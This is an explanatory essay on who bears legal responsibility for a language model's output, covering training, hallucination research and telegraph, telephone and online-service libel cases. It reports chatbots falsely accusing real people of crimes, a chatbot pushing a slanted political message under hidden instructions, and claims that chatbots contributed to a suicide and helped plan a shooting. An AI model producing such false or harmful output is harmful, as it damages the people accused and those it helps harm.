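# Whose Speech Is an AI Model's Output: the Developer's, the User's or Nobody's?

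## How a model's answer is made, and why it matters who said it

A large language model produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to look things up, draft letters and ask for advice, and some of the answers do harm, such as a false statement that ruins a reputation, usable instructions for a weapon or a slanted account of an election. When a newspaper prints a falsehood, someone at the newspaper chose the words, but a model's answer, or output, has several contributors, none of whom wrote it in the ordinary sense. The developer is the company that trains the model, the deployer is the business that builds it into a product (often the developer itself), and the user is the person who types the request.

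*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) recounts how legal scholars argued over whether machine output counts as speech well before chatbots were common, at first mostly about search engines and social media feeds. Judges now face this question too. In July 2026, Google failed to end a lawsuit by the American activist Robby Starbuck over false statements from its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

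### From training text to an answer

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer collects an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the way that text actually continues. OpenAI says the text for its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, came to more than ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on public material from the internet, public and private datasets, text that other models generated, and some data from users who allowed it, according to its *Transparency Hub*. So a vast number of people wrote the raw material, hardly any of them for this purpose. The developer decides what to include and what its filters remove, though no one at the company could read more than a tiny fraction of the text.

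Pretraining produces a base model, which is a probability distribution over text and holds no list of checked facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that such a model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Suppose someone uses the model to sort an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones, accepting as true any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting. A model sorts spellings well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

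Experiments support this. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to things that do not exist, cites several earlier studies which found that models are more likely to make up information about subjects that are rarer in their pretraining data. Private citizens are among the rarest subjects in that data.

The developer then turns the base model into an assistant through post-training. Human reviewers compare draft answers and rate them against a standard the company supplies, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Sometimes a second model does the rating, following written principles. The standard can include opinions. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), a court filing by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two American digital-rights groups, gives the example of a company telling reviewers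 to reward answers critical of abortion and mark down information about how to get one. The lasting tendencies this training produces are called trained dispositions.

Some of a model's dispositions are unintended. Kalai and colleagues argue that models confidently make things up partly because of the tests the industry uses to rank them. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance.

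Several developers publish a behaviour specification, a document that describes how the model ought to behave. Examples include OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Models don't always behave as specified, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons: training lags behind the document, sometimes teaches the opposite by accident, and can never cover every situation, and a model may learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. The developer therefore has large but incomplete control over this stage, and researchers have measured the extent of that control by experiment.

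When a conversation begins, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or deployer that users typically never see. The instructions may only ask for a cheerful tone, but they can also be used to push a message. When the chatbot of the social media company X kept bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated requests, CDT and EFF attributed this to instructions from X's programmers. The user then writes a request, which may be a few words or several pages long and is the only part of the input that the user fully controls. Many products also search the web and give the model pages written by third parties.

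OpenAI trains its models to follow a ranking when instructions conflict. A few of OpenAI's own rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below these are its other system-level instructions, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's, and finally defaults, such as those on style, which even a hint can override. (Deployers are OpenAI's business customers, which it calls "developers".) A user can influence an answer a great deal, but only within limits set by OpenAI and the deployer.

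The last step involves chance. The model works out a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one, with likelier tokens drawn more often, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer, and sometimes the deployer, can set how strongly the draw favors likelier tokens, but no one picks the word. Because of this random draw, the same request can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and on three tries got three different dates, all wrong.

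### One accusation, three requests

Ellen Marsh is an invented person. She keeps the accounts of a small school, has never stolen anything, and appears on the internet perhaps twice.

In request A, a user who dislikes Marsh writes a letter accusing her of taking money from the school and asks the model to correct the grammar. The model fixes two verbs and a comma and returns the letter.

In request B, a parent with no grudge asks, "Who is Ellen Marsh?" The model replies that she is a school bookkeeper who went to prison for embezzlement.

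In request C, a user asks for a story that will wreck Marsh's reputation but gives no details. The model makes up the missing sum, the forged invoices and the trial date.

The sentence that hurts Marsh could be nearly the same in all three cases. In A, the whole accusation comes from the user. In B, the user supplies only a name, and the accusation comes from the model's training and the random sampling of its words. In C, the malice comes from the user and the details come from the model.

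Request B closely resembles a real case. In August 2024 a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years. He had never faced any such charge, though the answer got the age gap between his children about right. He filed a complaint, and OpenAI replied that it concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that the product could now search the web, which made it more accurate.

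The list of risks in OpenAI's *Model Spec* divides the cases in much the same place. It puts spreading damaging misinformation about a person under "execution errors", where the model understands the task but gets it wrong. Harm that comes from doing what the user asked has a separate heading, "harmful instructions". C belongs there, and so does A if anything in the request shows that the letter is a lie. Some cases fall in between. For example, a user might ask how long Marsh spent in prison, a question that assumes the accusation is true. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises of this sort.

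### Some legal vocabulary

A carrier is a company that must transmit messages for anyone who pays, without favour. Telegraph and telephone companies are the standard examples.

A conduit is a party that passes on another person's words without shaping them. Carriers are usually conduits, but someone can be a conduit without any duty to serve the public, like a friend who delivers a sealed letter.

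In defamation law, a publisher is anyone who communicates a defamatory statement, meaning one that damages a person's reputation, to someone other than that person. A neighbour who repeats a damaging rumour over a fence is therefore a publisher. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defamation requires fault and publication but not a human author.

A privilege is a defence for someone who published a defamatory statement but had a good enough reason to pass it on. The most relevant kind here is qualified privilege, which protects a publisher only as long as it neither knew nor had reason to know that the message was wrongful.

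Notice means being told of a specific wrongful message or use. A company that knows generally that some of its customers lie does not have notice of any particular lie. It has notice of a particular answer once Marsh writes in to complain about it.

The requests differ under these definitions. In B the parent is a third person, so the accusation is published, if at all, when the answer appears on the screen. In A the only reader is the user who wrote the accusation, and nobody else learns of it until the user posts the letter. C is similar, since the user knows the story is false and has to send it to someone before it can harm Marsh. Holmen's case is unusual because he was both the subject and the reader. The digital-rights group Noyb, which filed his complaint with Norway's data protection regulator, argued that the answer was defamatory and broke European rules on the accuracy of personal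 data.

### Three questions that people run together

"Whose speech is it?" can mean who may claim free-speech protection for an output, who is answerable for the harm it does, or who deserves moral blame for it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

In the United States the First Amendment limits what government may do to speech, and Brown lists three parties who might invoke it for a chatbot's output: the model itself, its users and its developer. Users can argue for protection without identifying a speaker, because American courts recognise a listener's right, a constitutional interest in receiving speech whoever produced it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who notes that the protection extends even to the speech of foreign propagandists and the dead, because the audience benefits. The same paper objects that hearing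 a tree fall does not make the tree a speaker. Still, a law against chatbots that criticise the government could violate readers' rights even if nobody had settled whose speech the criticism was.

Free-speech rights do not make a speaker immune from liability. A newspaper, for example, still pays damages when it libels someone. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) likewise argues that the First Amendment does not excuse AI companies from liability for fraud or defective design merely because their product communicates. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes how lawyers now frame AI as either a speaker or a product. People can sue over a dangerous product even when no speech is involved.

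In the American case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. She also let claims of negligence and defective design go forward. Parties in newer cases are disputing the same two issues, free speech and liability. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who blames ChatGPT for helping a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense.

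On the question of blame, Brown describes an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that a language model cannot assert anything, because assertion takes a speaker whom others can sanction, and losing credibility is not bad for a model. If that is right, nobody in request B has accused Ellen Marsh of anything. The parent asked an innocent question, no employee of the developer had heard of Marsh, and the model asserted nothing. Marsh may still have a legal claim, since courts have long allowed defamation claims over human error in designing or operating a machine, even when no person meant to make the statement.

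In request C, the user is wholly to blame for the lie but may be only partly its author. The user meant to ruin Marsh, which is enough for blame, but did not choose the forged invoices. Brown also reports the philosopher Sarah Fisher's view that people who prompt a model generally have too little control over the result to count as its sole author.

There are three main views of whose speech an output is. On the carrier view, the developer transmits the user's words, much as a telegraph company did. On the developer-speech view, the output is the developer's speech because the developer's training shaped it. On the no-speaker view, no one says anything when a model produces text, whatever people later do with it. Only the carrier view has a long line of court decisions to draw on, beginning with cases about defamatory telegrams.

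## Telegraph companies and defamatory telegrams

The sender of a telegram wrote a message on a form at the counter, a clerk counted the words to work out the price, and an operator tapped out the text in Morse code. An operator at the other end wrote down what he heard and gave the copy to a messenger. Telegraph staff had to read a message to send it, whereas a postman could deliver a letter without knowing what was in it. So when a telegram contained a lie about someone, the company's employees had read the lie and written it out again.

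Judges in these cases rarely doubted that the telegraph company had published the defamatory telegram, but they disagreed about when to excuse the company from liability. In the 1890s a company could lose this protection if its clerk was careless. By 1940 one federal court doubted that a plaintiff could ever overcome it in a routine case.

### Slippery Sam

On January 19, 1893, Albert Blanchard handed in a message at the Western Union office in New Ulm, Minnesota. It was addressed to S. D. Peterson, a state senator from the town who was in St. Paul for the legislative session. It read, "Slippery Sam, your name is pants", and was signed "Many Republicans". Western Union delivered it to Peterson in a sealed envelope, and he sued the company for libel, which is defamation in writing or some other lasting form.

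The case went to trial four times and to appeal three times. In the first appeal, *Peterson v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1896), Chief Justice Start of the Minnesota Supreme Court found the defamatory meaning in the word "slippery". Citing the Century Dictionary, he took it to mean that Peterson was dishonest and likely to deceive people.

Peterson was the target of the libel, so handing him the envelope did not count as publication. But the operator in St. Paul had also read the message, and Start held that the company had "technically" published the libel by sending it to its own employee. In its 1899 ruling, the last of the three, the Minnesota Supreme Court added that if the New Ulm operator had taken the form and done nothing more, neither he nor the company would have been liable, however well he knew its contents.

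On the second appeal, Western Union made a new argument that because its operators worked by sound, the operator in New Ulm had in effect spoken to the one in St. Paul. Spoken defamation is slander, and the company maintained that a corporation could not be liable for slander. The Minnesota Supreme Court dismissed this argument in 1898. It reasoned that one written message had produced another, and that it made no difference whether the sounds in between went over a wire or to a secretary taking dictation.

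In 1896 Start said that Western Union had to transmit all proper messages but had no duty to send indecent or libellous ones, so its operators had to tell them apart. Because an operator had to decide promptly, without consulting a lawyer, the company was not responsible for his honest mistake about a message that did not look libellous. It could lose that protection if the wording was clearly open to a libellous meaning, no responsible person had signed the message, nothing suggested that it was in code, and the jury found that the operator had been careless or had acted in bad faith. Start thought Peterson's case a doubtful one and would have let a verdict stand either way. Still, one operator's carelessness could make the company liable, which is close to the ordinary rule for businesses.

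Disputes over damages kept the case going for years. The second jury awarded $5,200, which Start called "simply farcical", since the only other reader was an operator who would have committed a crime by repeating the message. The third verdict was overturned because the trial judge had let jurors award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, for mere negligence. As one example of negligence, the judge had cited Western Union's lack of a rule against unsigned libels. Its rule covered only profane and obscene language. The fourth jury awarded $2,000. On the last appeal the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the company was liable for its New Ulm agent's malice even if nobody above him knew of it, because otherwise the public would be "at the mercy of an unscrupulous telegraph operator". It also told Peterson to accept $1,000 or go to trial a fifth time.

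### What a clerk could be expected to notice

A federal judge in the same state soon set a lower standard for the clerk. In *Nye v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1900), Judge Lochren of the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Minnesota reconsidered and threw out the verdict from a trial he had presided over. One night in July 1899, W. H. Vanderburgh had sent two telegrams to Minneapolis from two telegraph stations in New York. In the first, he told an associate of the lawyer Frank Nye that someone called Pillsbury had "bought off" Nye in 1896. In the second, he told Nye himself that Nye would have supported Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president that year, if he had not been bought off.

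Lochren had told the jury that the first message could not make the company liable, since a clerk might suppose that Pillsbury had bought some claim or property from Nye. The jury awarded $500 for the second message, but Lochren later decided that it was no more clearly defamatory than the first. A clerk scans a telegram to check that it is legible and to count the words, and has no duty to censor it or right to question the sender. In Lochren's view the company should be liable only if a person of ordinary intelligence, knowing nothing of the people involved, would necessarily conclude that the message was meant to defame. Nye might have asked Vanderburgh for the information, and anyone who wanted to ruin Nye would be unlikely to send the accusation to Nye, who could destroy it.

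Lochren kept a minimum standard, under which a telegraph company could and should refuse a message that was plainly libellous and had no other purpose, just as a railway may turn away a passenger with a dangerous contagious disease. He thought a stricter standard would slow the service and expose companies to lawsuits from senders whose messages they refused and from people insulted by the messages they sent. He also worried that senders and recipients would conspire to stage libels and collect damages from "these supposedly wealthy corporations".

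Minnesota's own judges continued to expect more of telegraph companies. In the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Paton v. Great Northwestern Telegraph Co. of Canada* (1919), a stranger named Wilson walked into an office in the village of Baudette, asked the price of sending ten words to Alberta, pushed a dollar and a form through the window and left. The telegram was addressed to W. J. Paton, who was visiting his brother in Alberta, and read, "Wife caught in adultery with Cox. Come at once. Answer." The accusation was false, and Paton's wife, Edna, a village postmistress, won her suit against the company.

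The company argued that it had a privilege. The court agreed that it would have had one if the operator had acted carefully and in good faith, but upheld the jury's finding that he had not. It stressed that he sent a glaringly defamatory message for a stranger without making any inquiry. Lochren had thought such inquiries unworkable. There was also evidence of malice. W. J. Paton was a conductor on the railway that employed the operator, and the two had clashed over their duties, though the operator said he had not known any of the people concerned. The court left the jury to decide whether he had acted out of malice and, if so, whether to award punitive damages.

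### An excuse that rests on the service

Ten years after *Paton*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *Flynn v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1929), which later courts usually cite as *Flynn v. Reinke*. The court found that about half a dozen English-speaking jurisdictions had considered whether a telegraph company was liable for transmitting a libel, and it read most of the earlier cases as making the company liable for transmission alone. It took the small number of cases as a sign that telegrams were no great threat to people's reputations, and as a reason to consider the question afresh.

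Two men trading as Reinke & Court sent a telegram to Lawrence Flynn in Iowa, demanding that he settle a money matter or face a charge of embezzlement. Flynn sued them and Western Union for $10,000. The court rejected the company's argument that the telegram was not libellous, since it plainly accused Flynn of a crime. But the court dismissed the claim against the company before trial.

Libel required malice. Nobody supposed that Western Union bore Flynn ill will, but the law inferred malice whenever someone published a defamatory falsehood without sufficient cause or excuse. The case therefore depended on whether carrying messages for the public was a sufficient excuse, and Justice Owen weighed the value of telegraph service against the harm it did. He treated the telegraph as a public necessity and mentioned the relatives it called to a deathbed. In many small places the railway station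 agent sent telegrams as a sideline, and no company could staff such places with people able to judge whether "Slippery Sam" was a libel. A company that risked liability there might close the office. Asking a central office for advice would delay messages, and a Wisconsin statute required companies to send them in the order they came in.

Owen, however, thought the harm was slight because the few employees who saw the text did not know the person it concerned and forgot it. He borrowed a rule that courts were then adopting for businessmen who dictated defamatory letters to a secretary, and held that passing a telegram from agent to agent in the ordinary course of business was privileged.

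That settled Flynn's case because Flynn was the only person outside the company who had read the telegram. It left open what happens when the company delivers the libel to someone else, which does far more damage, and the next major case was about that question.

### The message to Father Coughlin

In 1936 Thomas O'Brien was the Union Party's candidate for both senator from Massachusetts and vice president of the United States. He had entered the race on the advice of Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan with a national radio audience. On September 30 an unidentified person brought a message for Coughlin to a Western Union branch in Boston. It was 1,461 words long, bore the name Robert Robinson and contained obviously defamatory statements about O'Brien. An operator finished sending it to Detroit by teletypewriter within an hour, and an employee later handed it to Coughlin.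 O'Brien sued Western Union only over that delivery.

A jury found for Western Union. O'Brien appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jurors that, as a matter of law, the company had no privilege. The First Circuit rejected the appeal in *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1940), and Judge Magruder's opinion became the fullest statement of why a carrier is excused.

Magruder began with the duty to serve everyone. Western Union carried messages between states, so the Communications Act of 1934 governed it. Section 202(a) forbade unreasonable discrimination among customers, with civil and criminal penalties. Magruder conceded that the act did not expressly require companies to accept defamatory messages, so any duty to do so had to be implicit in the ban on discrimination. But he reasoned that if federal law decided when a company could refuse a message, it should also decide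 whether the company was liable for sending one. Otherwise a state could hold a company liable for a message that federal law had required it to send.

He then considered the speed and volume of telegraph traffic. Western Union's Boston offices handled 72,626 messages on the day of the Coughlin telegram, and American carriers had averaged almost 200 million domestic messages a year over the previous twelve years. Clerks working at that rate could not think about what each message meant.

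Magruder explained why a telegraph company's privilege had to be broader than the sender's. Senders often have a privilege of their own, as when someone in good faith reports a suspected thief to the police. If the law protected the company only when the sender had such a privilege, a prudent company would have to hold each doubtful message while it investigated the sender, and the delay would often defeat the purpose of the sender's privilege. The company's privilege therefore had to cover some messages whose senders had no privilege.

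His last argument was that screening would make the harm worse. Clerks would send suspect messages up to a central office with lawyers, and as a message passed through "a hierarchy of reviewing employees" more people might read the libel than if the company had simply delivered it. This is the weakest of his reasons. Telegraph employees generally had to keep messages secret by law, and the judges in Minnesota and Wisconsin had thought the harm from their reading very small. If it is small when they transmit a libel, it is also small when they review one. The argument about labour is much stronger, at least where people do the reading. (AI companies now have software for that.)

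The privilege also had a drawback that Magruder did not discuss at length. Since nobody had identified the sender, Western Union may have been the only party O'Brien could sue.

### What counts as reason to know

By 1940 the privilege had a standard wording, in section 612 of the *Restatement of Torts*. The Restatements are summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, and courts may adopt them but need not. Section 612 gave a privilege to any public utility with a duty to transmit messages for the public. The privilege covered even an "obviously defamatory" message, unless the agents who transmitted it knew or had reason to know that the sender had no privilege to send it.

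In *Peterson*, a message that was libellous on its face was a warning sign and could be enough to put the case before a jury. Section 612 shifted the focus from the words to the sender. A clerk may accept even an obvious libel, since the sender may have good reason to send it. The privilege is lost if the clerk knows or has "reason to know" that the sender has no such reason, so the outcome can depend on what counts as "reason to know".

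Magruder read those words narrowly, to mean knowledge of facts, and refused to assume that clerks knew the law. In O'Brien's own case the law was unsettled. Courts disagreed about whether a citizen could safely publish damaging statements of fact about a candidate if he honestly believed them, and California's supreme court had recently reversed itself, so a counter clerk could hardly be expected to know the answer. Magruder concluded that if a company were ever liable for routine transmission, it would be only in the rare case where the clerk "happened to know" that the message was spurious, or that the sender was acting in bad faith to blacken someone's name.

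In *Von Meysenbug v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1944), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that the company had a "qualified privilege", which a telegram's contents and the manner of its delivery could not defeat. The telegram accused a woman of adultery with a married man and appears to have come from his former wife and their children, who did not accept the divorce. A stranger at the delivery address opened it by mistake. The plaintiffs needed separate proof of malice, bad faith or knowledge, and they had conceded that there was none. Edna Paton had won in Minnesota over much the same accusation, partly because the wording itself should have made the operator stop.

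Six years later another federal appeals court followed section 612 and reached a result closer to hers. In October 1946 Thomas Lesesne, an official of the South Carolina State Board of Health, hit and killed a woman with his car in Columbia. Willingham sent telegrams about it. One went to Lesesne's home and called him "a new deal tick" who had no licence to run through the streets killing women. Another went to Dr. James Hayne of the same board and accused Hayne and other politicians of trying to "fix" the death. A jury awarded Lesesne $2,000 against Western Union for the telegram to Hayne.

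In the Fourth Circuit's *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950), Judge Soper accepted section 612 as written and approved the trial judge's instruction that the company was liable if it knew or should have known that Willingham was acting in bad faith to defame. Soper repeated the usual reasons for the privilege, including the duty to serve everyone, which in South Carolina carried a $100 penalty for each breach, and cited *O'Brien* in support. He thought the telegrams looked like a citizen's permissible complaint to a public official about a subordinate's conduct, but that their insults and talk of political influence suggested spite. The jury had to decide whether the clerks had reason to know that spite was the motive.

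The two courts quoted the same rule but applied it differently. In the First Circuit, a clerk who read an abusive telegram and knew nothing else had no reason to know the sender's motives, while in the Fourth Circuit the abusive language itself could give him reason to know. Under the Fourth Circuit's reading, a company's protection from liability depends on how a jury later interprets a message's tone, so a clerk who wants to protect his employer has to judge tone too. Magruder's reading avoids this but makes the privilege almost impossible to defeat.

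Western Union also had a regulation that told employees to refuse profane, obscene or libellous messages and to ask a superior when in doubt. The clerk had not asked. When the case returned after a second trial, the Fourth Circuit held in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Lesesne* (1952) that breaking the rule could not make the company liable for a privileged message or excuse it for one that was not privileged.

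Soper also held that the clerks did not have to keep track of a customer's past telegrams. At the first trial, Lesesne's lawyers had shown the jury other abusive telegrams by Willingham to prove that Western Union should have known what sort of man he was. One, sent five weeks before the telegram to Hayne, called a lawyer a gangster. Another was sent five days before it, and a third ten months after it, too late to have warned anyone. Soper held that a company with so many clerks and messages could not keep in mind what a customer had sent days or weeks before, and he ordered a new trial because the jury had seen these telegrams. Messages about Lesesne himself that were sent at about the same time were admissible, since they bore on what the company knew. The privilege therefore depended on what the people handling a single message, or at most a small cluster of messages, knew at that moment.

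### A publisher with an excuse

Most of these cases hold that a telegraph company publishes a defamatory telegram even though the words are someone else's. Magruder asked whether Western Union was privileged to make the publication, a question that arises only if it made one. *Peterson* counted even one operator's transmission to another as publication. Soper described the rule as an extension of the law of privilege, which rests on a judgment that the public benefit of sending a message can outweigh the damage to a reputation.

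The second *Lesesne* decision is a partial exception. It held that under South Carolina law employees who pass a libel to each other in the course of their work do not publish it. The insulting telegram to Lesesne's home was therefore published only if the company should have expected his wife to open it, which was another question for the jury. But the court upheld the second jury's award of $1,833.34 for the telegram to Hayne, because the company had published that one by delivering it to an outsider.

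The sender was also a publisher, and had no carrier's privilege. According to the same decision, he published the libel as soon as he handed it over the counter. Reinke & Court remained answerable to Flynn after the company dropped out, and Lesesne sued Willingham as well as Western Union. So two parties could publish the same sentence and have different defenses. Under a rule that the company had published nothing, which New York judges later adopted for telephone companies, the telegraph company would have needed no privilege. Instead it had a privilege it could lose, though Magruder thought that would hardly ever happen.

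### When the company changed or supplied the words

Every reason for the privilege assumes that the words came from the customer, but sometimes they did not. In June 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, wired his buying agent in Kansas a message containing the word "bay", which meant "I have bought" in their private code. The agent received "buy", which differs from "bay" by one dot in Morse code. He bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000.

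Primrose recovered nothing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1894), Justice Gray held that telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike but were not common carriers in the full sense, like railways, which must pay for goods they lose. A clerk cannot see what a telegram is worth, and operators are likely to make mistakes when they translate it into another set of symbols. A company could therefore limit what it owed for its errors, though it could not escape liability for negligence altogether. Western Union's form offered to have any message telegraphed back for checking for an extra half of the fee, and capped liability for an unchecked message at the fee itself, here $1.15. Nobody suggested that Primrose had said "buy", and the dispute was over how much of the cost of the company's mistake he had agreed to bear.

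That bargain bound only the people who made it. Gray did not follow several earlier rulings that had refused to enforce such terms, because the plaintiffs in them were recipients, who saw the conditions only when the telegram arrived and so could not have agreed to them. A person defamed by a garbled telegram would have an even stronger objection, since she might never see the form.

Without such a cap, Western Union had to pay for its error in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Fort Smith Body Company*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1928. A Texas motor dealer had ordered truck bodies by wire, referring to an earlier order as "your number ten five one", and Western Union changed "your" to "four". The confused manufacturer asked its sales agent, who decided that the customer also wanted four of number ten and five of number one. The manufacturer built and shipped them, and the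 dealer sent them back. A jury awarded $310.81 for the freight both ways and the extra telegrams. Western Union blamed the agent for guessing when he could have asked. The court replied that whether a sensible person would have acted on the message was a question for the jury, which had found that the manufacturer acted reasonably. The case was about negligence, and nobody raised a privilege.

Neither telegram was defamatory, but a Canadian case involved both defamation and words that did not come from a customer. In January 1879 the St. John *Daily Telegraph*, a newspaper in New Brunswick, falsely reported that John Silver & Co., clothiers in Halifax, had failed with heavy liabilities. The report had come over the wires of the Dominion Telegraph Company, whose St. John manager sold news to the paper at a price per hundred words. Someone in Halifax compiled the news for him. The paper ran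 a correction the same day, but one firm stopped dealing with Silver, and a jury awarded Silver $7,000.

In *Dominion Telegraph Co. v. Silver* (1882), the Supreme Court of Canada held the company responsible, though it ordered a new trial because the damages were too high. Chief Justice Ritchie saw no reason why a newspaper should be liable for a libel but not the business that prepared it. The company had no duty to spread rumours about a clothier's credit, and it made money by doing so. The later arguments for the privilege would not have helped it much, because there was no customer it had to serve and no sender whose motives a clerk would have had to guess.

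Of the three requests about Ellen Marsh, request A most resembles *O'Brien*, because the accusation is the user's own. Request B is closer to *Silver*, although no one at an AI company compiled the accusation, whereas Ritchie thought that someone working for the telegraph company had compiled the news from Halifax. Two of his colleagues dissented, and a modern developer could make much the same argument as they did. They said that the company had gathered the news as the newspaper's confidential agent, at its request, and that only the newspaper had chosen to publish it. Ritchie answered that collecting, transmitting and printing the story were parts of one transaction, and that the libel could not have reached the public without all of them.

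## Telephone companies, online services and knowing participation

In 1969 Leroy Anderson was the presiding bishop of 65 churches in western New York. Donald Jackson, who had a weekly programme on a Buffalo radio station, kept urging his listeners to call two telephone numbers. Callers heard recordings that accused Anderson of misconduct, including fathering children by women and girls in his church. The recordings played automatically on equipment that Jackson leased from the New York Telephone Company.

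Anderson tried to get a court order against Jackson and asked the police to step in, but neither effort succeeded. The county's social services department gave him a letter saying it had no record of him as a father in such a case, and he took it to the telephone company's Buffalo office. The person in charge there dialled the number, listened, and sent him to the area manager. The manager heard the recording, read the letter and said he would try to get Jackson to stop, but Jackson added new accusations. The company's lawyers advised that it had no right to interfere, and Anderson sued the company for defamation.

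Unlike most telegraph clerks, New York Telephone's managers had received a complaint, had a document that cast doubt on the worst accusation, and could listen to the recording at any time. If knowledge alone could make a carrier responsible for a customer's words, New York Telephone should have been responsible for these.

### The test for a mere conduit

The trial judge dismissed the case because he found that the company had not published anything. In 1973 a majority of the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, ordered a new trial. Judge Gabrielli summarized its reasoning in the New York Court of Appeals' *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974). The majority thought a company that did nothing after learning what the messages contained showed reckless disregard for whether they were true, and so lost any privilege it might have had. The judges borrowed this standard from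 libel suits against newspapers. They wanted the company at least to contact the sender, a duty they did not consider "unreasonable or onerous", and to leave the telephone in place if it found "even a small evidence of truth".

Justice G. Robert Witmer dissented. He reasoned that a telegraph company's agents themselves pass on a libel, but a telephone caller speaks directly to the listener. Witmer thought it made no difference that Jackson had used a recording or leased the machine from the company. Someone who hires out a loudspeaker for a defamatory speech does not publish the speech, even if he knows what is in it.

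Witmer then stated his reason in general terms, which later courts used as a test for a mere conduit. The company had not helped to prepare the message, had not exercised any discretion or control over its communication, and had not "in any way assumed responsibility" for it. Since he found none of the three, he did not have to decide whether one alone would turn a conduit into a publisher. Knowledge is not one of the three factors, so a supplier that knows exactly what its customer is saying can still be a mere conduit.

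Witmer also argued that even if the company had published the recordings, it would have the telegraph companies' qualified privilege unless it had reason to know that Jackson had no privilege of his own. Jackson did have one, because the law let him criticise a public figure like Anderson as long as he did not knowingly or recklessly say anything false. He testified that he relied mainly on his own knowledge of Anderson. Two of Anderson's ministers told the court that they had believed the recordings, and Anderson conceded that many of their details, apart from the scandalous accusations, were accurate. The company's area manager, who had one letter to go on, could hardly have worked out who was telling the truth.

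Witmer worried more about how the majority's rule would affect other subscribers. He imagined a political party whose volunteers telephone voters with a prepared criticism of an official, who complains that parts of it are false. The company would have to monitor the calls, investigate the facts and perhaps cut the party off. If it got the facts wrong, damages after the election would be little use to the losing candidate. He would have held that the Constitution forbids any rule requiring a telephone company to end a customer's service without a hearing or some other independent review.

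In October 1974 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, adopted Witmer's dissent and reinstated the dismissal. Gabrielli, joined by Judge Wachtler, wrote separately because he thought the point about publication was enough to decide the case. He wrote that a publisher must have "a direct hand in disseminating the material", and he compared the telephone company to suppliers of office machines. IBM would not be liable if a customer typed a libel on a leased typewriter, nor would Xerox if a customer copied one on a leased photocopier, even if the companies had notice. On this reasoning, it did not matter what Anderson had told New York Telephone.

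An obvious weakness in the comparison is that IBM plays no part in what happens on a typewriter after leasing it out, whereas New York Telephone connected every call to Jackson's recording and could physically have stopped. Gabrielli replied that the company had even less control than IBM because, as a public utility, it had to make its equipment available for any legal use. Its regulated terms of service let it disconnect customers only for certain reasons, which did not include defamation. A New York court had also ruled that it could not make customers state their names and addresses on such recordings. This answers the objection for a company that has to serve everyone, but a company that may choose its customers and write its own terms would need a different answer.

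### A library or a newspaper

Fried (1999), in *Dodging the Communications Decency Act when Analyzing Libel Liability of On-line Services*, sorted those who pass on an author's words into three groups. Primary publishers, such as newspapers, approve the content, and the law treats them much as it treats the author. Distributors, such as libraries and bookshops, are liable only if they knew or had reason to know of the defamatory content. Suppliers of equipment, such as telephone companies, are not considered publishers, even after being notified of the content. The online services of the 1990s did not fit neatly into any group.

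CompuServe, an early online service, paid an independent company to manage its Journalism Forum. A newsletter available to subscribers there defamed a business, which sued CompuServe. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated the service as "an electronic for-profit library" and held that it was not liable. CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it went online, and the court thought reading everything it carried was no more practical for CompuServe than for any other distributor.

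Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. It published guidelines for its bulletin boards, used software to scan every posting for offensive language, and let volunteers or contractors called Board Leaders delete messages. In October 1994 an unknown user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of "major criminal fraud". Prodigy pointed out that its boards received 60,000 messages a day, too many for anyone to read.

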